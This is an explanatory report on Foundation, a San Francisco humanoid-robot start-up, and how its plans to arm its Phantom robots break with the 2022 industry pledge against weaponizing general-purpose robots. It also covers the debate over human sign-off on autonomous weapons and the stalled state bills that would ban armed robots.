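# Foundation's break with the robotics industry over arming humanoid robots

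## What Foundation did and what other robot makers had promised

Foundation Future Industries (Foundation) is a San Francisco start-up that makes humanoid robots, which have two legs, two arms and roughly human size so that they can work in places and with tools made for people. It started in April 2024, according to CNBC. Its founders were Sankaet Pathak, the investor Arjun Sethi and the Marine Corps veteran Mike LeBlanc. Pathak runs the company; his previous one, a financial-services business called Synapse, went bankrupt. Foundation dismissed LeBlanc for cause on 25 November, according to its December 2026 press release. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) describes the suit he has since filed against the company and Pathak.

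Foundation's robot is called Phantom. The company's demonstrations up to the autumn of 2026 featured the MK-1 version, which is 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 175 pounds and carries up to 44 pounds, according to NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*. Its successor, MK-2, came out in November 2026. The company lists MK-2 as six feet tall and about 195 pounds, with a sustained load of 200 pounds.

Pathak wants Phantom to do a great many things. He told Newsweek that the first step is a robot able to do "anything humans do", and the company markets MK-2 for mines, ports, construction sites and production lines as well as for defence. Commercial customers lease a Phantom for about $100,000 a year and military customers buy at similar prices, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. All this makes Phantom a general-purpose robot, meaning one that its maker sells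 for many tasks and to many kinds of customer, as opposed to one designed for a single job such as carrying a gun. (NewsNation describes Foundation's robots as designed specifically for combat, which is hard to square with the ports and the production lines.)

The label matters because six robot makers pledged in an open letter of 6 October 2022 (the "2022 letter") not to arm their general-purpose robots. Foundation did not exist at the time, so it broke no promise of its own, but it went against a commitment that well-known firms in its industry had made about exactly this class of machine.

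### The Washington Post report

In July 2026 the Washington Post published a long article on Silicon Valley's growing enthusiasm for autonomous weapons. The reporter, Ian Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, opens with Pathak looking for his next business and settling on humanlike robots with weapons. (A reprint carries the date 21 August, but the original is a month older. 商傳媒's *矽谷加速發展武裝機器人 美國防部推動部署引倫理爭議* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, had the same material on 21 July, and Egypt Independent's *Armed robots, new military technology backed by Washington* calls it a Monday report, which points to 20 July.)

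Duncan's story begins with Foundation, but most of the rest concerns government. Duncan reports that the Pentagon is rewriting a Biden-era policy on autonomous weapons, and that in a June 2026 memorandum the president told officials to take account of how fast AI is improving. A Senate defence bill would have the Pentagon "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force. The Armed Services Committee had already rejected the strictest limits that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed.

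Duncan writes only that Foundation "says" it holds a $24 million Pentagon contract and has tested its robots in Ukraine. A day later, 商傳媒 reported both claims as fact. Both are disputed. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) found no such contract with Foundation in federal spending records, and it quotes a journalist who travelled with the company's team and says the robots never crossed the Ukrainian border.

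The most concrete detail in the article is a video from May 2026 in which Phantom gingerly loads a mortar. Arming, or weaponization, means fitting a robot with a weapon, or building or training it to use one. A robot that brings soldiers water and batteries is in military use but unarmed. Loading a mortar is a crew member's job, so a robot that has learned to do it has learned part of how to use a weapon. The video therefore seems to show arming, though only barely.

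There is little evidence of anything further, and most of it comes from Pathak. Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a reprint of a BBC report, reports his promise that MK-2 will have hands with wrists that help it fire weapons. According to Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, he says that the American military pilot goes no further than handling weapons, while testing in Ukraine includes weaponization. This is hard to reconcile with his mid-July interview for Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), in which, according to Politis, he expected to start testing weapon options "as early as next year". The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* reports that no humanoid robot has fired a weapon in a conflict. So far, Foundation's break with the industry consists mostly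 of a declared aim and some design work towards it.

### Two refusals in one sentence

Duncan calls the launch of Foundation in 2024 "a radical step" because many in the industry had long opposed "letting autonomous devices decide where to attack without human sign-off", and because other leading robot companies had promised "not to arm their creations".

(The year is a bit off. Focal News reports that Foundation first pitched its robots for factories and warehouses and turned to defence over the course of 2025, so the radical part probably came after the launch.)

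These are different objections, which is easy to miss when reading the sentence. The promise not to arm is about which machines carry weapons, so a company that has made it cannot put a rifle on its humanoid even if a person aims and fires every shot. The opposition to machines that decide where to attack is about who picks the target, and it applies equally to a humanoid, a drone or a gun bolted to a ship. Egypt Independent nearly merges the two in its summary of the article, writing that the opposition to machines choosing targets "has been accompanied by" the pledges, as if robot makers and arms-control campaigners had been asking for the same thing.

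An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human sign-off is a person's approval of each attack before the machine carries it out.

In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls a robot's movements or decisions. If a soldier in a bunker steers a general-purpose robot, aims its rifle and pulls the trigger, the robot's maker has done what the signatories of the 2022 letter pledged not to do. But a person chose the target, so someone who objects only to autonomous weapons would have no reason to object. Something close to this has already happened in the United States. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that Dallas police killed a suspect in 2016 by using a robot to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper. Phantom can also be controlled remotely. EY's *Humanoid robots going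 to war?*, a copy of a CNET hands-on, describes its writer using a virtual-reality headset to make one walk and punch.

American warships carry a cannon called the Close-In Weapon System, which shoots down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it finds a missile and fires without a person approving the shot, since there is hardly time for approval. That makes it an autonomous weapon by the definition above. But it is a single-purpose machine, not a general-purpose robot, so a company could build it and still keep a promise not to arm humanoids. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, uses "killer robots" more narrowly, for systems that select a target and take a life without human control or judgement. The gun would fall outside that description when shooting at missiles, its normal targets.

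**An unarmed supply robot.** Pathak says that humanoids can already move supplies in and out of buildings and map their interiors for soldiers. Even if such a robot found its own way with nobody at the controls, it would not be an autonomous weapon, because it attacks nothing. Neither refusal rules out this work. Sacra's *Foundation's Dual-Use Humanoid Strategy* reports that Figure, a rival maker of humanoids, still refuses all defence work, which is a stricter rule than a promise not to arm robots.

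Both objections apply to a humanoid that fires on its own, which is roughly what Pathak eventually wants. He told Duncan that he would taper human involvement when speed is essential, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives by acting.

This last case is why Duncan's sentence fits Foundation, whose chief executive rejects both kinds of restraint. It fits others less well, because a firm can keep its humanoids unarmed without taking a position on missile-defence guns, and a campaigner can oppose autonomous weapons without objecting to a remotely controlled rifle.

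### Whom the article quotes, and on what

Nearly all the people Duncan quotes are discussing targeting rather than whether a humanoid may hold a gun. Guterres calls the idea of robots taking human lives "morally repugnant" and wants international law to ban such systems. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, sought guarantees that the Pentagon would not use the company's model Claude to power fully autonomous weapons, arguing that it was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. OpenAI said in principles published in July 2026 that it will not back weapons that run on its models unless they have "appropriate levels of human authorization".

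Even the roboticist in the article addresses who should choose targets rather than whether robots should be armed. Duncan introduces Ryan Gariepy, who founded the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics in 2009, as one of many who have promised not to turn robots into killing machines. But he credits Gariepy with making Clearpath the first company in the industry to join an international campaign against autonomous weapons, in 2014. Gariepy's argument is also about autonomy. He asks whether people would let a robot handle all their email, and says of the technology, "They fail in unexpected ways." This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the rifle, but it does little to support a ban on arming robots at all.

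Pathak is the only person in the article who argues about whether robots should be armed, and he argues that they should. He says one cannot refuse to weaponize robots "because no one else shares that", and he names China and Russia. Those are countries, but the promises came from companies, several of which plainly did share that view. Whether a promise among companies can do any good when governments have made none is a fair question, but it is separate from whether anybody holds the view.

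Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, says the American military would use more advanced autonomous weapons where commanders had already decided to use force and had legal clearance. "The last point of human responsibility changes," he says, but under Pentagon policy the responsibility does not go away. Even if he is right, there is still no human sign-off in the sense defined above, because a commander can be answerable for a strike whose target a machine picked without anyone approving the individual attack. The Senate bill, as Duncan describes it, would require human responsibility, which is weaker than sign-off. OpenAI's "appropriate levels" of authorization is also weaker, because it could mean a person approving every shot or a commander approving a whole operation. Duncan notes that much of the debate depends on a few words of this kind.

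### Three positions

The robot makers that signed the 2022 letter pledged not to arm general-purpose robots, whether a person or a program does the aiming. The pledge binds only the companies that signed it and does not cover drones or ships' guns.

Some people want a law, binding on everyone, that keeps the decision to use force under human control. Guterres is asking for a treaty, and Gillibrand tried to put limits in an American statute. Anthropic wanted something similar from the Pentagon, but by agreement and only for its own model. A law of this sort could permit a humanoid with a rifle as long as a person chose each target. Supporters of human control also differ in their reasons. Guterres says the decision to take a life "must remain forever human", so better software would not change his position. Gariepy objects that the technology "is not ready yet", and presumably one day it might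 be.

Foundation rejects both rules, and Pathak answers them separately. In response to the letter's signatories, who want special treatment for humanoids, he told Euronews that he sees no reason to handle humanoids differently from armed drones or uncrewed ground vehicles, the wheeled or tracked military robots that are the main ground robots in Ukraine. This does not address human sign-off, since a person can steer a drone or a ground vehicle and fire its weapon. His argument against sign-off is the one about speed, in which a robot has less than a minute to act. Foundation could still sell an armed Phantom that fires only after a person approves the shot. Pathak has said that testing of weapons on Phantom might start in 2027, but he has described robots that make their own decisions in battle only as a future he can envision.

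## The pledge not to arm general-purpose robots and the reasons for it

Clearpath Robotics, the Canadian firm that Ryan Gariepy co-founded, was apparently the first robot maker to take a public stand, and in 2014 its quarrel was with autonomy, not with guns. Gariepy drafted an open letter, which the company published on 13 August of that year and which Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reproduces in full. (Stop Killer Robots is the campaign that Clearpath was supporting. It wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.)

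Gariepy defined a killer robot as a system in which no human makes the final decision to take a potentially lethal action. He said the term did not cover every machine built for the military, or every machine that acts without human direction. Clearpath's clients included the American and Canadian defence departments, and it intended to keep supplying autonomous vehicles to the military for jobs such as logistics and reconnaissance. It gave up only armed robots "that remove humans from the loop", so the statement would have allowed a Clearpath vehicle with a machine gun fired by a soldier.

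Boston Dynamics' conditions of sale included the broader refusal to arm robots, no matter who fires the weapon. In June 2020 the Massachusetts company put its four-legged robot Spot on sale online for just under $75,000. Buyers had to agree not to arm it or intentionally use it as a weapon, according to *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale*, an Associated Press story republished by CBS News. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* describes the terms more broadly, adding that customers may not use the robots to enable weapons or to harm or intimidate people or animals.

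Boston Dynamics' reason was commercial as much as moral. Michael Perry, its vice president for business development, said the goal was "to make sure people trust robots", according to the Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*. He gave the example of a would-be customer whom the company turned away for wanting Spot in a haunted house. The robot would not have been used as a weapon there, but the company did not want people to learn to fear its product.

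In 2022, people posted videos of legged robots with high-powered guns strapped to them, and some of the videos explained how to do the conversion. Crowe (2022) reports in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that some of the robots came from companies that later signed the letter. Terms of sale had evidently not prevented this. The immediate worry behind the letter was therefore hobbyists mounting guns on robots, not armies or humanoids.

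### What the six companies promised

Boston Dynamics led the effort. The other signatories were Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged warehouse robot; the legged-robot makers ANYbotics, from Switzerland, and Unitree, from China; Clearpath; and Open Robotics, which maintains ROS, free software that many robot builders use. The pledge's full text is in Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*.

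The pledge covers "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". The companies do not define the phrase, but they describe such robots as cheaper, more autonomous and easier to operate than earlier ones, and able to reach places that those could not. They object to weapons on these robots whether "remotely or autonomously operated", so the pledge applies even if a human must approve the weapon's use. Clearpath went further on this point than it had in 2014.

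Each company promises not to weaponize its own robots "or the software we develop that enables advanced robotics", and not to support others in doing so. Without the software clause, a company could leave its own robots unarmed but license their software to an arms manufacturer. The promise is awkward for Open Robotics, which gives its software away. In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, Open Robotics concedes that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to stop people from building weapons with ROS. It promises instead to withhold its expertise and labour from anyone who tries.

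The pledge is less strict about customers. The companies will review how buyers intend to use the robots "when possible", but they do not promise to refuse a sale, take a robot back or switch one off, although a company that knowingly sold to someone planning to mount a gun would presumably be supporting weaponization. The review also depends on customers being honest about their plans.

The signatories also pledge to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk, but they name none. Such features might include a sensor system that shuts the robot down when it detects a gun's recoil, or software that the owner cannot alter to add a trigger. A company could keep this promise by studying such features and deciding not to use them.

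The companies admit that their pledge "alone is not enough". In their last commitments, they ask policymakers to prohibit misuse of these robots and call on everyone else in robotics to make similar pledges. The request for a law matters because the letter includes no inspections and no penalty for breaking the pledge. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that the public has to be able to trust the technology and that this requires "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it".

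One sentence in the pledge looks like an exception. The companies say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use" for defence and law enforcement. Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, takes this to mean that the signatories still see a use for armed robots, but not in private hands.

The pledge does not criticise existing technologies, which would include armed drones and guided missiles, but this does not seem to permit the signatories to build new weapons for governments. The promise itself has no exemption for government customers, so Agility would break it by mounting a rifle on its warehouse robot for the US Army, even if the order were lawful. The signatories are not, however, asking anybody to disarm.

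### The argument for the pledge

The letter's case against arming these robots comes down to four premises:

1. Robots of this kind are widely available to the public.
2. They can get into places where people live and work, including places that earlier machines could not reach.
3. Weapons on such robots create new risks of harm and serious ethical problems.
4. Armed versions damage public trust in the unarmed ones, which could do a great deal of good.

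The companies conclude that they should not arm the robots or help anyone else to, and that governments should prohibit misuse.

The signatories do not spell out what is new about the risks, but it is easy to infer. A person who wants to shoot people in an office has to go there, and may well die there. A robot that climbs stairs and opens doors would let the same person do it from a van down the street. An armed vehicle the size of a car cannot enter the building, and a rifle on a tripod cannot move. The signatories are worried about the combination of a weapon, remote operation and access to indoor spaces in a product that anyone with the money can order.

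The argument about access is stronger for humanoids. Foundation's *Master Plan* argues for the human shape because "the world is built for humans" and machines should therefore adapt to human spaces. The ability to operate in those spaces is the robot's main selling point and also what the signatories fear.

Availability is a weaker point against Foundation. Phantom leases for about $100,000 a year, and the company could restrict an armed version to armies. (Then again, Spot cost $75,000 when Boston Dynamics first worried about who was buying it.)

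The worry about private misuse does not explain why the pledge also covers armies. If an army bought five hundred armed humanoids, kept them in a locked armoury and never lost one, that worry would not apply, yet the pledge would still forbid a signatory to supply them. There seem to be two possible reasons for extending the refusal to armies.

One reason not to arm general-purpose robots is that the software would spread. Once a maker has developed software that lets its robot hold, aim and fire a rifle, the same software could run on every unit of that model, including the ones in warehouses. Someone would then only need to steal or copy the software, which is much easier than developing it. The companies do not make this argument explicitly, but it would explain why they included software in the pledge.

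The other possible reason is public trust. A general-purpose humanoid is the same machine in war and at work, so people who have watched one kill someone on the news may not want it carrying boxes behind them or helping their mother out of bed. Missiles and armoured vehicles don't raise this problem because workers don't share shifts with them. This gives the signatories a reply to Pathak's remark that he sees no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones or ground vehicles. It also explains why the companies wanted the whole industry to join, since someone frightened by one company's armed robot is unlikely to check who made the next robot they see.

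So in the dispute with Foundation, a lot rests on the premise about trust.

### How good is the evidence on trust?

The companies assert that armed robots "will" harm public trust, but they cite no survey or experiment. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing one group of people a legged robot or a humanoid firing a gun, showing another group the same robot doing something harmless, and asking both whether they would accept an unarmed one at work or at home. General polls about autonomous weapons would not answer the question, because a person can oppose such weapons and still be happy to have a robot unload a lorry.

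The signatories and their allies can cite only anecdotal evidence. Ventresca reports that the New York Police Department cancelled a $94,000 lease on Spot in 2021 after a public outcry about privacy and aggressive policing, which shows that a robot maker can lose a contract because of public hostility. But New York's Spot was unarmed, and people objected to the police having it at all, which suggests that keeping guns off robots will not prevent distrust. The damage was also not permanent, at least with this customer. The department was using Spot again by the time state legislators in Albany proposed a ban on armed robots, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

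According to the same article, New York legislators said their bill was partly a response to public backlash over videos of robots and drones with flamethrowers and other weapons. People therefore disliked the armed robots, but the premise depends on whether they also came to think worse of unarmed ones. The legislators do claim that armed robots harm trust in the technology. Since they use nearly the same words as the 2022 letter, their claim is better evidence of the letter's influence than of public opinion.

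Small drones are a possible counterexample to the premise. Soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from the kind of drone that hobbyists use to film weddings, and a sceptic could say that people still hire wedding photographers who use them. A defender of the pledge could reply that drones stay outside, while humanoids are meant to enter people's homes. Both arguments are guesses. The premise is plausible, and a company that hopes to sell robots for homes has good reason to act on it without waiting for proof, but it does not show that Foundation's plans would harm the rest of the industry.

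### Some hard cases

The companies had hobbyists in mind, but the pledge does little to stop them because they have not signed it. Gizmodo's *This U.S. State Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots* (2023) reports that Throwflame opened a waiting list in June 2023 for the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower on it. A signatory would break the pledge if it knowingly sold a robot for this purpose, but not if it sold the robot in good faith. The signatories wanted a law because, after a good-faith sale, they could do little beyond enforcing their terms of sale.

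Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter* notes that Boston Dynamics supports using Spot to inspect unexploded bombs and suspicious packages. A robot carrying only a camera is unarmed, but bomb squads also use disrupters, devices that break up a bomb before it can go off, often by firing a jet of water at it. The letter does not define a weapon, so it is unclear whether a disrupter counts. A disrupter is obviously not meant to hurt anyone, and it would be odd if a pledge against threatening people stopped a robot from making a bomb safe.

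In Dallas in 2016, police used a bomb-disposal robot as a weapon against a person. The pledge does not cover a robot built only for bomb disposal, because it is not general-purpose. If police used Spot in the same way, they would be arming a general-purpose robot, and Boston Dynamics could not help them without breaking the pledge.

The pledge also does not cover purpose-built armed vehicles. A signatory could design a tracked gun carrier for an army, provided it did not reuse the software from its general-purpose robots. That condition could be hard to meet, because a company that already knows how to make a machine cross rubble will not want to start over.

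The case closest to Foundation's is a company that also sells its factory humanoid to an army. The pledge allows the sale, and soldiers may use the robot to carry crates, but the company must refuse if they ask for help mounting a rifle on it.

The letter's language fits robot dogs better than humanoids. The companies write of "adding weapons to robots" and of "the attachment of weaponry". To arm a robot dog, someone has to build a bracket, a mount and a way to work the trigger. A humanoid could pick up an ordinary rifle with its hands, with nothing attached, and its training would make it dangerous.

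If a signatory had made the video of Phantom loading a mortar, it could argue that it had not added a weapon to the robot. It would be harder to argue that it had kept the promise about software, and harder still to argue that it had complied with Boston Dynamics' own sales terms, which prohibit using the robots to enable weapons. A version of the pledge written for humanoids would need to mention training explicitly.

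### Too narrow, and not everyone signed

Within days, Catherine Connolly welcomed the letter in Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand*, but pointed out that it covers only one class of robot and leaves the signatories free to work with armies and police forces on other kinds. She also quoted James Vincent of The Verge, who observed that even the robots the letter covers could do surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers.

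Connolly's best example involved Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. Another Hyundai subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a walking robot with weapons for counter-terrorism missions. Hyundai Rotem said in a press release that a different military robot it made, with both legs and wheels, was based on Spot. Connolly did not say that this second robot was armed, and Hyundai Rotem had not signed the pledge. But if a sister company armed a design derived from Spot, Boston Dynamics would have to explain how that was consistent with its promise not to help others arm robots.

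The objection describes the letter correctly, but the signatories never claimed to be doing more. Connolly treats the letter as a sign that companies recognise the dangers of autonomy in weapons, and she wants states to agree on a law that keeps weapons under meaningful human control. The companies made a different point and took no position on autonomy, though a campaigner could reasonably wish they had. Boston Dynamics has never opposed military work as such. It won a contract of nearly $10 million from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in 2012, and it has pitched its robots to armed forces for logistics, rescue and the inspection of dangerous places.

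Ventresca names Tesla and Ghost Robotics among the companies that did not sign. Tesla had shown a prototype of its humanoid, Optimus, the week before, and the Department of Homeland Security was deploying Ghost's robot dogs on the Mexican border. Tesla's absence matters more for humanoids. Only two of the six signatories, Agility and Boston Dynamics, were American companies with a two-legged robot, so in 2022 the letter covered only a small part of the American humanoid business.

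Foundation's *Master Plan* contrasts the company with "most humanoid companies in the U.S. that have committed to non-weaponization". This contradicts Pathak's claim that "no one else shares that" view, unless he meant only countries.

Figure, the Californian humanoid maker, was not among the six signatories, and the evidence about its policy is second-hand. Pathak told Sacra in an interview that Figure "has sworn off doing anything in defense", but he is a competitor who gains from the contrast because it leaves the military market to him. The company values on Figure's site, which mention "safer, more efficient workplaces and homes", fit a civilian business, but a company could hold all of them and still sell to an army. Pathak's remark is therefore reasonable evidence of Figure's reputation in the industry, but only weakly supports the claim that Figure has made a binding commitment.

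### Turning the pledge into law

The signatories asked for legislation, and Boston Dynamics lobbied for it in its home state. In 2023 Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed a Massachusetts bill against armed robots, which both the company and the ACLU of Massachusetts supported. The ACLU's *Lawmakers File Bill to Ensure Responsible Use of Robots* quotes Brendan Schulman, Boston Dynamics' head of policy, who tied the bill to the letter and repeated that makeshift weapons "threaten public trust". According to The Robot Report, a Boston Dynamics lawyer testified for a later version before a committee in July 2025, as did an industry association for makers of drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

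The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The bill would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon". A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody and up to five years in state prison. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

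The bill would apply to hobbyists, whom the pledge cannot bind. Unlike the pledge, it would also cover every kind of robot, including drones and purpose-built gun carriers, whoever makes them. Throwflame might argue that a flamethrower is a tool for burning brush and so falls outside the bill, which defines a weapon as something designed to threaten or injure a person.

The police could use an armed robot only to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the second permission as covering "emergency situations involving imminent threats", which makes it sound broader than it is. Under the bill's wording, officers could use a robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but not to kill a suspect, as the Dallas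 police did.

The bill is much more lenient than the pledge on military use. It exempts the Defense Department, the National Guard, and defence companies for any robot within the scope of a Pentagon contract. If Foundation moved to Massachusetts and the Pentagon ordered an armed Phantom, the company could legally build it there, while Boston Dynamics, also in Massachusetts, has pledged not to arm its robots. A company arming humanoids for Ukraine's army would need a waiver from the state's attorney general. The bill would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement between Foundation and the pledge's signatories, who have backed it.

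The bill went to the Senate's budget committee on 21 May. The legislature's formal session ended on 31 July, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed the bill in that committee at the end of August. The near-unanimous House vote may be a weaker sign of the bill's prospects than it seems. Young reports in *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill* that legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017.

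California, where Foundation is based, came closer to banning armed robots. Both chambers passed a bill in 2024 with a fine of $100 to $2,000, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024). The maximum fine is about a week's rent on a Phantom, and the bill exempted Pentagon contractors working on Pentagon contracts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024), he supported the bill's aim but wanted police to be able to use remotely operated robots with "less-lethal force" against armed, barricaded suspects. A follow-up bill went back to a Senate committee in March 2025, the last step listed in CalMatters' *SB 93* (2025).

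New York's bill has also stalled and was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025). It would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots and drones in the state. A separate New York City proposal from April 2026 would stop the city's police from using armed robots, or from using any robot in a way that is substantially likely to injure someone, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026).

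Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* on 30 November 2026 that Americans still had no laws protecting them from police use of armed drones and robots. The California bill also failed over police use. It is strange that the effort stalled over this issue, since the companies were mainly worried about private citizens and nobody in these debates seems to be defending hobbyists.

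### Do the signatories still stand by it?

Boston Dynamics still appears to stand by the pledge, judging by its public conduct. The letter was still on its website in August 2026, and in testimony in 2025 the company committed to supporting criminal penalties for what it had promised not to do. The other five signatories' 2022 signatures are weak evidence of their policies in 2026.

Unitree is the signatory whose compliance is in doubt, because its robots have since appeared in Chinese army exercises. That alone does not prove the company broke its promise not to arm its robots or support others in doing so, since an army can buy a robot dog through a reseller and mount the gun itself.

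## How Foundation moved from factory robots to weapons

Foundation never signed the 2022 letter, so its break with the industry has no obvious date. Duncan, in the Washington Post, dates it to the company's launch in 2024, while Focal News reports that Foundation turned to defence during 2025. Foundation's own statements suggest that it took on military research in 2024 and began talking about weapons in the second half of 2025. Because the letter permits military research but forbids weapons, 2025 is the better date.

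### Robots for factories and homes

Pathak co-founded his previous company, Synapse, in 2014. It connected financial apps such as Mercury and Dave with insured banks, so the apps could offer accounts without becoming banks. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, the same month Foundation started. CNBC reported that by late June, more than 100,000 Americans had been locked out of a combined $265 million in deposits for over a month. The bankruptcy trustee found that the partner banks held $85 million less than they owed depositors, and could not say where the money had gone.

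Pathak's new company was already looking for investors. In a fundraising document that CNBC obtained, Foundation said it was building humanoids to take over human work "in factories, warehouses and eventually homes". It also said that General Motors had committed to invest, would be the first customer with a targeted order of $300 million, and was letting Foundation collect training data in its factories. A GM spokesman said the carmaker had never had any agreement with Foundation and called claims to the contrary "fabricated". GM had met the company's executives a few times. LeBlanc confirmed GM's account and said he was embarrassed that such marketing material existed.

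The pitch is unreliable about GM, but it is good evidence that the founders wanted investors to think they were building a factory robot. That is hard to reconcile with Duncan's article, which opens with Pathak settling on armed humanoids as his next business. Some venture funds refuse to back weapons, so a founder with a military plan might have kept quiet about it. Still, anyone who dates the break to 2024 needs some sign of weapons from that year, and the pitch contains none.

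The funding round closed in August 2024 at $11 million. The main investor was Tribe Capital, the venture firm of Foundation co-founder Arjun Sethi. American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup* quotes Todd Baker of Columbia University, who was amazed that investors would fund someone who had "just walked away from the bomb crater he created". Foundation raised more money in early 2025, bringing its total funding to about $21 million, according to Sacra's company profile *Foundation*.

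### Military work without weapons

Foundation acquired its military business by buying another company. Will Knight reported in WIRED in July 2026 that Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics a few months after its own founding. Boardwalk worked closely with the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a nonprofit laboratory in Florida known for its work on humanoids. The purchase brought Foundation government contracts, so it was doing military research well before the turn to defence that Focal News describes.

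Pathak says his interest in defense came before the factory work. In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, an interview with Asplund, he says he "only wanted to do defense" when he was starting the company. He wanted robots that could one day build cities on other planets, and he thought the military was the best place for them to learn. When he talked to the Defense Department, it mostly wanted help with maintenance and logistics. Factories needed the same work, so he decided to serve both markets.

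The interview dates from early 2025, since Pathak expects his first deliveries that April and May, and Sacra's *Humanoids Win Through Factory Deployments* gives the year. He was therefore speaking after the Boardwalk purchase, and his recollection doesn't match the 2024 pitch and fits poorly with the rest of the interview. Pathak also says that before starting Foundation, he and a co-founder toured "tons of factories" and chose the human shape because of what they saw. Someone with no interest in industrial customers would probably not have started that way. He may have been interested in both markets from the beginning and told each audience about the one it cared about.

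Pathak does not mention weapons in the interview, and the 2022 letter allows the military jobs he lists. Judging by its public statements at the time, Foundation could have signed the letter in early 2025 without giving up any of its business.

It was still presenting itself as a factory company that summer. In theCUBE's *Sankaet Pathak, Foundation Future Industries* (2025), a video interview from 20 June, Pathak's subject was "infinite labor" and repetitive factory tasks. On 8 July he told Haute Living (2025) that the goal was to "fully automate work in factories and warehouses". The magazine had asked how he balanced innovation with ethical responsibility, and he answered that products should serve a future of abundance while "minimizing harm". (A luxury lifestyle magazine is admittedly not where most people would announce a plan to arm robots.)

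### The first talk of weapons

On 25 November, Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) reported Foundation's explanation that people would operate the robots and make the final decision on whether to fire. This was meant to reassure, but it implied that the robots would be armed. Three days later, Miller's Newsweek feature *Ultimate Warrior?* (2025) reported that the team expected humanoids to be weaponized for military use.

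Pathak then criticized the refusal to arm robots. In Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (17 December 2025), he says that pretending robots need no weapons "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". He does not name the letter, but he is plainly rejecting its central promise.

NewsNation said Foundation was "breaking ranks" with the companies that had made the pledge. Its report is probably also from 2025, because it gives a target of 10,000 robots for "next year", and Assembly Magazine gives the same target for 2026.

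The talk may have started earlier in private. In *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots*, de Boer describes LeBlanc meeting Yehuda Kaploun, Trump's nominee for antisemitism envoy, over cocktails at the Waldorf Astoria in Washington, where they discussed robot guards for diplomats and synagogues. De Boer adds that Foundation openly welcomed weapon attachments and that LeBlanc dismissed other companies' pledges to stay out of military work. The article is undated, but Kaploun was still a nominee, so the meeting probably took place in 2025.

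Focal News reported that the turn to defence surprised some Foundation employees and led at least two to quit. "Nobody was comfortable with it," a former employee said of the move into weaponry. This account rests on one unnamed person, and the article reads like a condensed version of another outlet's reporting, so the number of resignations is not very reliable. But the timing matches Foundation's public statements. It also makes sense that weapons upset people more than military contracts did, since the company had held those since it bought Boardwalk.

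The founders' reasons for changing course are less clear than the timing. Pathak's moral and strategic arguments are one possible reason, and money is another. Sacra reports that Figure, which stayed out of defence, had raised $1.5 billion, roughly seventy times Foundation's total at the time. Tesla was not competing for military customers either. A small company had an obvious reason to enter a market that its richest rivals were avoiding. But this explains an interest in defence better than an interest in guns, because Foundation could have sold the army unarmed robots and faced just as little competition from Figure.

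### Washington and Eric Trump

In February 2026 the founders said they had taken the idea of armed humanoids to the government. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026), drawing on reporting by the television station NBC Bay Area, describes "active discussions" with administration officials about putting weapons in the robots' hands. LeBlanc called the robots "great weapons". The account comes from the company's leaders and does not identify the officials or include their replies.

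Eric Trump, the president's son, became Foundation's chief strategy adviser in March, according to *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, a reposted news interview with Pathak. He is also an investor. On 23 April he and Pathak appeared on Fox Business, where he praised robots that "fist-bump you" and predicted uses for them in industry, the military and hospitality. The presenter, Maria Bartiromo, told viewers that the company had just won a $24 million Pentagon contract.

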